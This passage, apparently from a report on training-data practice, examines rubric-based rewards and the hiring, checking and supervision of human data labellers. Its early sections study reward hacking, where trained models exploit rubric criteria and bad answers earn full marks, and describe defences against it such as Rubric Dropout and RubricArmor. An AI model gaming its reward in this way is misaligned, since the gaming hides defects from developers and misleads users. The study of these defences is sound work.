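Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the damage. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked about as well as the proposed method and required no regrouping or rewriting. In science, however, the rewritten groups did clearly better than the simpler alternatives.

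Every trained model in the table still did much worse than the untrained one on the physicians' agreed criteria. Points still add up across groups, so adding material still raises the score. Scoring by groups also did slightly worse than the simple sum on questions about research literature, where the user wants a broad survey.

The easiest improvement was to add one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised the weighted-sum model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, and the grouped version's to 43.1, without reducing scores on the question-specific criteria. The researchers don't count the new criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, but that is little reason for a buyer to avoid it.

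### Dropping criteria at random

Another repair keeps the rubric unchanged but varies which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The method scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

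The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the models on separate tests every 20 training steps. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters.

| | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
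| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the science model scored 67.5 at its best checkpoint, ten points above the late average with dropout. Occasional checks by an independent judge, which would let a developer find and keep that checkpoint, therefore probably help more than dropout, though a developer can use both.

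The amount of dropout matters. Late in the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still. Rubrics also tend to contain near-duplicate criteria, and dropping near-duplicates together worked better than dropping criteria individually. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

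### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that automates the search for bad answers that score well. A model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. One judge checks that the answer earns full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real. A further model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that it preserves the valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

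In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer earned full marks until the system added a criterion for the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Rubrics from RubricArmor were right 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. When the system wrote trial answers without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so the attempts to exploit it account for much of the gain. Models trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

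In the main experiment, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and made the repairs, so a defect it cannot detect could survive every round. For a medical rubric, a clinician should write some of the bad answers, starting with mistakes they have seen patients or colleagues make.

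## Choosing who labels

Even a well-tested rubric depends on the people who write it and grade with it. Whoever chooses them has to decide who can do the task and whose judgement should count. A paediatrician knows better than most people what dose of paracetamol is safe for a baby, but has no special authority on whether a condolence message sounds warm. A project goes wrong if it puts factual questions to a popular vote or uses a skill test to decide whose taste counts.

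### Tests, credentials and language checks

To choose labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked applicants to flag sensitive text, rank model answers, write replies to delicate requests, and list the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. Ouyang and colleagues also did the flagging and ranking themselves. They looked for applicants who matched their choices about 75% of the time and whose written replies scored an average of 6 out of 7.

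Asking applicants to do a sample of the job is sensible. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a long line of research in which structured behavioural assessments predicted performance better than CVs or informal interviews. Evidence from labelling is thinner. OpenAI also hired labellers from the same vendors without screening them. These labellers agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, against 72.6% for the screened team. The test did not obviously make labellers more consistent, though agreement does not show that their labels were correct.

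Short tests also let many weak applicants through. Suppose the pass mark is 75%, and in the long run one applicant would get 80% of the test items right and another would get 70%.

| Long-run accuracy | Chance of passing a 20-item test | Chance of passing a 60-item test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 70% | 42% | 24% |

The longer test separates the two much better, but long tests are better suited to quick tasks. CH-Wang and colleagues measured seven minutes for a difficult comparison, and at that rate 60 items would take seven hours.

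A professional licence shows that someone has trained in a field, but not that they can write a clear criterion, as the many revisions to ProfBench's rubrics showed. Claims on a CV need checking too. In a study by Aka and colleagues, an AI system interviewed applicants for a junior software job. About 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the system rated "Not Familiar". A human expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the system's judgements about whether a candidate had shown a skill.

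Self-reported fluency is a weak language check. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited crowdworkers through a filter for fluent English, and two of the workers answered in Spanish. Published evidence that language certificates predict better labels is hard to find. A safer check is to have candidates do a short sample of the actual work in the dialect that the model's users speak.

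### Interviews run by AI

Mercor puts every applicant through a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. According to Contrary Research, applicants can retake it up to three times, and Mercor reuses a successful result for other compatible roles. Retakes help people who had a bad day, but they also let more people pass by guessing. An unqualified applicant with a 20% chance of passing once would have a 49% chance over three independent attempts, and could then use that pass for later projects.

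The largest experiment on such interviews, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, covered about 70,000 applicants. It randomly assigned applicants to an AI or a human interviewer, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Job starts rose by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, both counted among all applicants, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Since the two rose almost equally, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those who started after a human one. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), so the result is weak evidence about labelling.

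Aka and colleagues studied an AI interview system made by micro1, a recruitment company that now also sells training data. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, but only half of the recruiters saw the reports on these interviews. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen each one. Of the finalists chosen with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points.

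The AI reports helped most with junior candidates, whose CVs contained the least information. When one junior candidate had passed the final interview and another had failed, predictions based on conventional information ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time. Adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For more senior roles, the figure rose from 78% to 86%, so a vendor may gain less from the reports when recruiting experienced doctors than when recruiting new graduates. Two of the paper's authors work at micro1. The paper did not measure how well the successful candidates later did their jobs.

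Compulsory AI interviews also drive applicants away. Three quarters of those invited to micro1's 30-to-40-minute interview did not complete it. Aka and colleagues suspect that many were less keen to find a job, because people who failed the interview were still more likely than dropouts to report a new job five months later. But Aka and colleagues also report that, in an experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026, *A Brave New World of Hiring*), a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the number of people who continued their applications by about 53%, and put off women and the best-qualified applicants most.

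*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, adds that such interviews can reward a style of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. Most labellers work in writing, so a vendor that needs scarce experts could let applicants complete a short written sample of the work instead.

### Selecting people who agree with the researchers

When the answer key is the researchers' opinion, a screening test selects people who share it. Suppose 70% of applicants have the researchers' taste and match them on 80% of items, while the other 30% match them on 70% of items. Given the pass rates in the table above, that second group would make up 18% of those who pass the 20-item test and 11% of those who pass the 60-item one. A longer test measures skill better, but if the items are matters of taste, it also admits a smaller share of people whose taste differs from the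 researchers'.

Experts and the public can disagree about whether a chatbot conversation is safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations and kept the ratings of 104 of them. The majority disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

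A labeller who always sided with the public majority would have matched those experts 66% of the time and failed a 75% cut-off. The experts may often have been right. The conversations were also written to provoke the chatbot, so ordinary requests would probably cause less disagreement. But a reward model trained only on labellers who passed would learn the experts' view, with no sign in its training data that most of the public sometimes disagreed.

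Labellers can come from many countries and still hold a narrow range of views. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT labellers, the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, and Americans, at 17%, but OpenAI had chosen all of them partly for agreeing with its researchers. A project can avoid this problem by basing the pass mark for its screening test only on items with settled answers, such as whether a cited law exists.

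### Where labels depend on the labeller

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities. The table shows which differences between groups were statistically significant.

| Quality | Gender | Age | Politics | Ethnicity |
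|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men lower | No | No | No |
| Stereotypical bias | Men lower | No | No | No |
| Helpfulness | No | Ages 51–60 lower | No | No |
| Sensitivity | No | No | Conservatives higher | Black raters higher |
| Emotional awareness | No | No | Conservatives higher | Black raters higher |

Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the rating scale. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.38 among women and the same among men.

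In one comparison of whole conversations, preferences between models varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talked to two models at once and picked the better one. The researchers ranked 28 models separately for each age, political and ethnic group. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, came second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those over 54. All three researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

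Labellers' nationality may affect which models they prefer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold conversations with 21 models and rate the answers. One model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because rankings were unstable even among random samples of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so part of the difference may come from what they asked.

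Other studies found little or no effect:

- For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario by choosing between two actions. Across about 23,000 judgements, choices were consistent across nationality, age and gender.
- *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports no significant effect of gender or age on labels of sexist tweets, but a significant effect of ethnicity. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. Even so, the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on about a quarter of the tweets.
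- In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), location, language and experience had no significant effect on whether people preferred safer answers. With only 57 participants, the study could easily have missed one. Speakers of South Asian languages were an estimated 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the safer answer.

Differences between groups of labellers depend on the question, and a person's group poorly predicts how that person will label. To find out whether groups matter for a task, a buyer can have several people from each group label the same 100 items. If people from different groups disagree no more often than people from the same group, strict quotas for each group are probably not worth their cost.

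### Asking labellers to reflect on their standpoint

Two 2026 experiments tested whether labellers draw on their own experience more when a task invites them to. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender for harmfulness. Sixty of them first read a short scenario, such as a public meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their lives. A model turned their replies into a first-person account they could consult while labelling. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

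| | With reflection | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Ratings of "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Explanations that drew on the labeller's own position | 50.8% | 20.8% |

The last row comes from 240 explanations by 24 of the participants. Agreement was low in both groups because the researchers wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently.

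The researchers recruited about half of the participants for their direct experience of the subject, for example as migrants. These participants' harm ratings did not differ detectably from the others'. Munir and colleagues infer that people recruited from a group won't necessarily use their experience when labelling, which is a problem for any project that relies on quotas alone.

The participants who reflected may also have guessed that the researchers hoped they would notice more harm. Munir and colleagues argue that this would have made the ratings converge, but the ratings spread out. However, they would also have spread out if only some participants had guessed this and changed their ratings to match. The researchers did not train a model on the labels, so it is unclear whether reflection leads to a better model.

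Arzberger and colleagues asked thirty crowdworkers to reflect on their judgements as they labelled. The workers judged whether short texts were fair, marked the words that had influenced them and named the parts of their identity that seemed relevant. Many worked more slowly and considered other people's views, and some changed their minds. The study had no comparison group, and some participants found the exercise emotionally demanding. The exercise took 32 minutes on average, so this kind of reflection suits a small set of contested items better than thousands of routine comparisons.

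### When 70% prefer one answer

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and no fact could settle the matter. If a project takes the majority vote of three randomly chosen labellers, A wins with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A reward model trained on single labels would learn the true split. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

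If the project trains on majority votes instead, the gap grows to ln(0.784 / 0.216), or 1.29, and the reward model predicts that 78% of people prefer A. Majority voting helps remove mistakes, but here it makes a real minority look smaller than it is.

Training the language model can then remove the minority's answer altogether. If the model starts out giving A and B equally often, and β is the weight of the penalty for straying from that starting point, the ideal result of training is

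P(model gives A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85/β))

The model gives A 70% of the time when β is 1, 85% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. With no penalty, a model trained to maximise the score would always give A.

If 70% of users prefer answer A and everyone must get the same answer, always giving A is the best policy. Whether it is fair depends partly on whether the same people lose repeatedly. Over ten such questions, a typical user is disappointed about three times if a different 30% lose each time, but if the same 30% always lose, they are disappointed all ten times. In Kirk and colleagues' representative American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models shown.

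### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the 70–30 split | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | The sample matches the population, but A still wins | Enough labellers from each group |
| Separate reward models | Each side can get its preferred answer | Enough data for each side, and a way to tell which side a user is on |
| Keeping disagreement in the data | The split stays visible, but the developer must decide how the model should respond | Several labels per item |

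Quotas help most when the available labellers differ from the model's users. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. When only men chose, the whole population was worse off on average than when a representative sample chose. When only white people chose, average welfare was no lower, but people who were not white were worse off.

Quotas achieve little if labellers have only similar answers to choose from. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People within each country preferred answers expressing widely different values, but the English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of those preferences. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values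 only 15% of the time. Asking it for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, at almost no cost.

In Zhang and colleagues' training tests, models learned minority values well from the more varied answers and hardly at all from the usual ones. A model judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the tests show what a model can learn but don't measure how satisfied people would be. Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

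Separate reward models can serve both sides, but each has less data to train on. Splitting 10,000 comparisons among 20 groups leaves 500 for each, which is probably too few, judging by Raghavendra and colleagues' results. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) address this shortage in *PLURAL* by using language models to turn survey answers into preferences. They generated about 500,000 comparisons from the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries, then trained a separate language model for each of five countries directly on that country's comparisons. This reduced the gap between a model's answers and a country's measured cultural profile by up to 27.7%.

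People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their countries' values. But a typical answer can still differ from what a particular user wants, and a single model for each country doesn't account for the wide differences Zhang and colleagues found within countries. Letting users choose between styles is probably safer than guessing their preferences from nationality.

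Ali and colleagues tested ways of keeping disagreement among raters. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

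Keeping every rating produced about three times as many training examples as using one label per item. The extra data can't be the main reason it beat majority voting, because averaging also used one label per item and did nearly as well. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less informative, because raters disagreed on about 85% of items, which left little data. The experiment measured only toxicity, so it does not show that minorities were more satisfied with the models.

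Keeping every label, with an anonymous code for each labeller, is the best default because it adds almost no cost once a project has paid for several labels per item. It also lets the developer try the other remedies later, whereas individual labels can't be recovered from a file of majority votes.

### Who gets the work and who is shut out

The pool of available workers limits all of these choices. Kirk and colleagues could get census-matched samples only in Britain and the United States, and Prolific's workers elsewhere were mostly in Europe and North America. All the participants spoke English. Agarwal and colleagues had to leave Malaysia and Zimbabwe out of their human evaluation because Prolific had too few people there. Mercor's contractors come from more than 45 countries, with India the largest source and the United States second, according to Contrary Research.

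Clients' language preferences can exclude people even within a large pool. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, reports that clients strongly prefer European Spanish to Latin American dialects. That preference may suit a product for Spain, but a model for Mexican users needs Mexican labellers.

The gender balance of labellers depends heavily on where a project recruits. Mushro surveyed 30 labellers in Latin America, and 68.8% of respondents were women, but nearly all those recruited through Mechanical Turk and the survey company Qualtrics were men. Mushro argues that care duties and economic instability draw women into labelling, and that platforms reserve the better tasks for people with credentials or company ties. The survey is better evidence of how exclusion happens than of how common it is, because the sample was small and self-selected and Mushro is affiliated with Sapien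 AI, a data-labelling company.

One woman in the study, a mother of two in Caracas, starts looking for tasks at four in the morning. If she logs on 15 minutes late, they may all be gone. Offering tasks first come, first served favours people who can watch a screen all day. A project can avoid this by reserving tasks for each labeller.

Income is harder to trace because few studies record it. PRISM's questionnaire asked about employment, education and religion, but not income. Indirect evidence suggests that financial pressure leads people into labelling jobs at very different levels of pay. In Mushro's survey, 71.4% of respondents had two or more jobs. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the best-paid labellers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

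The poorest people may never reach the screening test. Mushro acknowledges that the survey over-represented workers with reliable electricity and internet access, and online labelling also excludes people without them. A long, unpaid interview is another barrier for people who can't give up an hour for a job they may not get.

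## Checking labels and supervising the people who make them

A labeller who passed a screening test can still tire, misread a changed instruction or start guessing. Projects therefore keep checking labellers' work after hiring them, mostly by six methods.

| Method | What it catches | What it can do to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | Guesses, slips and unclear items | Little, unless managers treat every disagreement as a mistake |
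| Gold questions | Inattention and misread instructions | Fails careful people if the answer key is debatable |
| Reviewers | Poor reasoning and faulty instructions | Gives useful feedback or contradictory orders |
| Time limits | Skimming, or padded hours | A maximum can push people into rushing or unpaid work |
| Activity tracking | Claimed hours that nobody worked | Penalises reading and thinking |
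| Detection of AI-written work | Text copied from a chatbot | Can lead to false accusations |

### Repeated labels

When several people label the same item, a single differing label often suggests a mistake, while widespread disagreement often suggests that the item is unclear. But this check misses any mistake that the labellers share. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec argued in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (August 2026) that agreement can show that labels are repeatable but not that they measure the right thing. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Several interviewees accepted the point but still aimed for high agreement, because outsiders expect it.

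A project can also give the same person the same item twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose this for preference comparisons, where a careful labeller may legitimately disagree with an expert. Suppose 70% of careful people would choose answer A in every pair. A careful labeller and a careful expert then agree on

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of pairs. A labeller who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees with the expert on 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 50%, or 56.4%. An expert would have to check thousands of labels to tell these two people apart. If both labellers see some pairs twice, and a careful person changes their mind 5% of the time, the careful one repeats 95% of their choices and the guesser 86%.

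Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels per labeller an expert would need to inspect on four real preference datasets. Three required roughly 100 to 500, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, required far fewer. These figures come from a probability model that treats carelessness as random guessing, but a labeller who always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and pass the repeat test.

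Repeat tests, in which the same person labels the same item twice, are also rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported one. There is no agreed waiting time between the two labels, and if the gap is too short, people may remember what they chose.

### Gold questions

A gold question has an answer that the project fixed in advance. The project mixes it in with ordinary items and compares the labeller's choice with the key. Suppose there are 20 gold questions and the pass mark is 16. For a labeller who matches the key with probability *p* on each question, the chance of passing is

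P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k = 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 20 right.

| Long-run match with the key | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 4% |
| 75% | 41% | 59% |
| 70% | 24% | 76% |

If the questions have settled answers, the test passes most good labellers, but it also passes two in five of those who are wrong a quarter of the time. If the questions are about contested preferences, a labeller who matches the key 70% of the time may be working carefully but have different priorities from whoever wrote the key, and the test fails such a labeller about three times in four.

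Experts can disagree substantially about which of two AI-written reports is better. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long reports that AI systems had written after searching many sources. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.428.

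Agreement varied by topic. The last two columns below are calculated from the published kappas, assuming that chance agreement is 50% and that another expert's choices are the answer key for the 20 questions.

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement | Chance of failing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% | 58% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% | 63% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% | 72% |
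| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% | 80% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% | 83% |

The team made these pairs hard on purpose by keeping only the two best reports on each question. An answer key agreed on by several people might also be easier to match than one expert's choices. Still, a project that took its gold questions from pairs like these would reject most of its qualified experts.

Lv and colleagues admitted only experts who scored at least 80% on a test of 20 practice pairs. The researchers had agreed on the answers after long discussion, and a debrief followed the test. During the main work, 5% of each batch was gold pairs from the practice set. The team paused and retrained anyone whose accuracy on these pairs fell below 80% over a window of 50 items.

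That last rule is ambiguous, and both readings cause problems. If the window covers 50 items of all kinds, it contains only two or three gold pairs, so one mismatch is enough to suspend an expert. If it covers 50 gold pairs, an expert has to judge about 1,000 pairs to fill it, which is nearly all of the roughly 1,060 pairs each expert judges. A buyer should ask how many gold questions each decision to suspend someone is based on.

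Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions that have a near-certain answer and look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those it is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They suggest having experts filter the candidates and using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions per project.

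The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 labellers from Prolific. Some gold questions were real comparisons, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared labellers who got every gold question right with those who missed at least one, looking at their accuracy on the other questions. The gap was larger when the gold questions were real comparisons, so real comparisons were better at identifying careless labellers. The experiment is weaker evidence that gold questions make labellers more careful. Accuracy on clear questions also reveals little about how well a labeller handles difficult ones.

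Both papers also analyse bonuses mathematically. If a labeller gets a bonus for scoring above a threshold, adding gold questions makes the score more reliable but lets the labeller ease off until they are only just above the threshold. The remaining uncertainty about who earns the bonus therefore falls slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that a bonus that rises steadily with the score does better. The buyer's loss from being unable to observe effort then falls in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. These theorems assume that labellers weigh money against effort in a particular way, which real labellers may not do.

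Any gold question can have a wrong answer key. If labellers who do well on the other questions keep missing the same one, the project should recheck the key before it penalises anyone. Labellers should also be able to see which question they missed and challenge the key.

### Reviewers

A reviewer can find out why a label is wrong, which a score cannot show. Lv and colleagues asked their experts to explain each choice in one to three sentences. A lead reviewer then checked a random 2% of the finished pairs and every pair on which an expert had reported low confidence. Rejected pairs went to new experts, and the original experts kept their full pay. The random sample contains about 113 pairs, or roughly 21 labels per expert. That is enough to reveal a misunderstanding that many experts share but, by Liu, Wang and colleagues' estimate, too few to judge any one expert.

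A reviewer who finds a bad label also has to work out what caused it. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A labeller judges tone by spotting keywords instead of reading | Give feedback or retrain |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not say whether to count repeated mentions | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility | The text lacks the information the label requires | Add the information or drop the item |
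| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values | Define the question more narrowly |
| Identity | A model answers when the project wanted a person's preference | Exclude the label |

Widespread disagreement among labellers more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible, in which case new labellers would disagree too. Managers often assume instead that the labellers made errors. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and others that managers responded to such disagreement by rejecting many labellers' work and refusing to pay for it.

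Harvey and colleagues drew the five causes from the literature and the interviews, and propose using them to diagnose problems. They did not test whether projects that do so produce better data. All ten interviewees were researchers in North America, so the study is a poor guide to management at large vendors.

For *You Could Be Next*, an investigation published by The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Lawyers, designers and scientists complained that inexperienced managers at the data vendor Mercor gave contradictory instructions. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris said that workers who asked careful questions could receive in reply a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment".

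On one Mercor project, thousands of people moved to a new chat workspace to do the same job for less pay. The company had removed the help and support channels, and nobody could send direct messages or find a team leader. Workers could not find out whether they had to repeat their assessments. A project run this way loses its labellers' questions, which are the cheapest source of information about faulty instructions.

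### Time limits

A minimum time per comparison catches labellers who choose without reading. Lv and colleagues expected each comparison to take 10 to 15 minutes and flagged any that took less than three. They also limited labellers to four hours of work without a break and 30 pairs a day, which would take five to seven and a half hours at the expected pace.

Companies set a maximum or target time per task to control costs and stop people from padding their hours. How this affects the labels depends on whether a careful person can finish in that time. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while the time allowed shrank. One retail expert's target for writing requests designed to make a model fail dropped from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half.

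People across the industry told Dzieza that when a developer changes its request between batches, each task can take longer than the vendor's quote allowed for, and that the vendor then cuts pay or tells labellers to work faster.

Chris responded by doing some of the work unpaid, turning off the time-tracking software while he read instructions and whenever he passed the target. He had seen colleagues mention in the group chat that they had gone over the target on a difficult task, and those colleagues were gone the next day.

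Unrecorded, unpaid work also makes the vendor's time records inaccurate. If a task takes five hours and the labeller records three and a half, 30% of the work is unpaid and the time target looks realistic. The vendor may then quote the same figure to the next client. A project can avoid this by setting targets from a pilot in which labellers are paid for every hour, and by timing the task again whenever the instructions change.

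### Activity-tracking software

Chris had to install a program called Insightful, which recorded what he did on his computer. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it displayed a message asking whether he had been working, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software so the company can be sure they are not cutting corners.

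Concern about cheating is reasonable, because some labellers do it. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a person who had earned almost $2,000 on Scale AI's platform Outlier and complained about others who tried to "cheat and scam the system". But software that records typing and mouse movement captures little of the reading that makes up much of a labeller's work.

*digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) is a first-hand account of being monitored on an AI training platform, which Salomons joined in late 2025. Salomons had no objection to the monitoring program counting hours, but it also gave a productivity score that seemed to depend on mouse movement, and anyone who scored below 65% risked restricted access to work. Salomons got into the habit of moving the mouse while reading, and stopped accepting tasks that involved long texts or video. If other labellers did the same, the tasks that needed the most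 attention would go to people who didn't mind a low score or had found a way to fake a high one.

This is one person's experience on an unnamed platform, so it shows how a crude score can backfire but not how often. Tracking also raises privacy questions. In October 2026 the campaign group noyb filed five complaints under European data protection law about the tracking of workers on Outlier (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

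A buyer that pays by the hour needs a record of the hours worked. A timer that runs while a task is open provides one without recording everything else on the labeller's computer. The buyer can judge quality from the labels themselves.

### Labellers who use AI

Data companies sell human expertise, so they forbid labellers to use AI. Training on other models' output can also make a model gradually worse, which is called model collapse. Employees of these companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggled to keep out AI-written work, and two of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled with this too.

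Time pressure can make the problem worse. When the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she turned off Insightful, the tracking software, so it recorded nothing of what she did next. She asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her request harder for them to answer, then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human. This kind of rewriting can defeat a detector that relies on style.

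Detectors also flag work that people wrote themselves. Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 submissions, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 80 AI-written submissions and 45 human ones, so 36% of its flags are wrong. These rates are invented, but the share of false flags rises as cheating gets rarer. A flag should therefore lead to a conversation with the labeller, because someone who wrote a rubric can usually explain why a criterion is there and what they left out.

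Whether AI help is harmful depends on what the buyer wants. The Skywork labellers did their best work under a protocol that allowed search engines and AI assistants. A chatbot that helps a labeller check a date may improve the label, but if it chooses the answer the labeller is supposed to prefer, the buyer has paid human rates for a model's preference. The instructions should list which uses are allowed, because if labellers secretly break a total ban, the buyer can't tell which kind of help they used.

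### Dismissal without explanation

Dzieza found that workers on Data Annotation Tech, Surge AI's platform, often learn they have been dismissed only when they log in and find no tasks. They call this "the dash of death". A Texan with a master's degree in divinity, who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable feeling, found that his tasks had disappeared and the support button had stopped working. He wondered whether he had worked too much or the quality of his work had slipped, but had no way to find out.

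Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the jobs are project-based contracts, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. Hagberg attributed many of the complaints to "misalignment of expectations" between a full-time job and project work. This reasonably explains why projects stop, but not why a person who reports a slow task should disappear from a project that continues.

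Dzieza's interviewees may not be typical, since people with grievances have more reason to talk to a journalist. Some also reported good pay and enjoyable work. But the complaints recur across several companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, also covers unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work. The union campaigns for these workers, so it is not neutral either.

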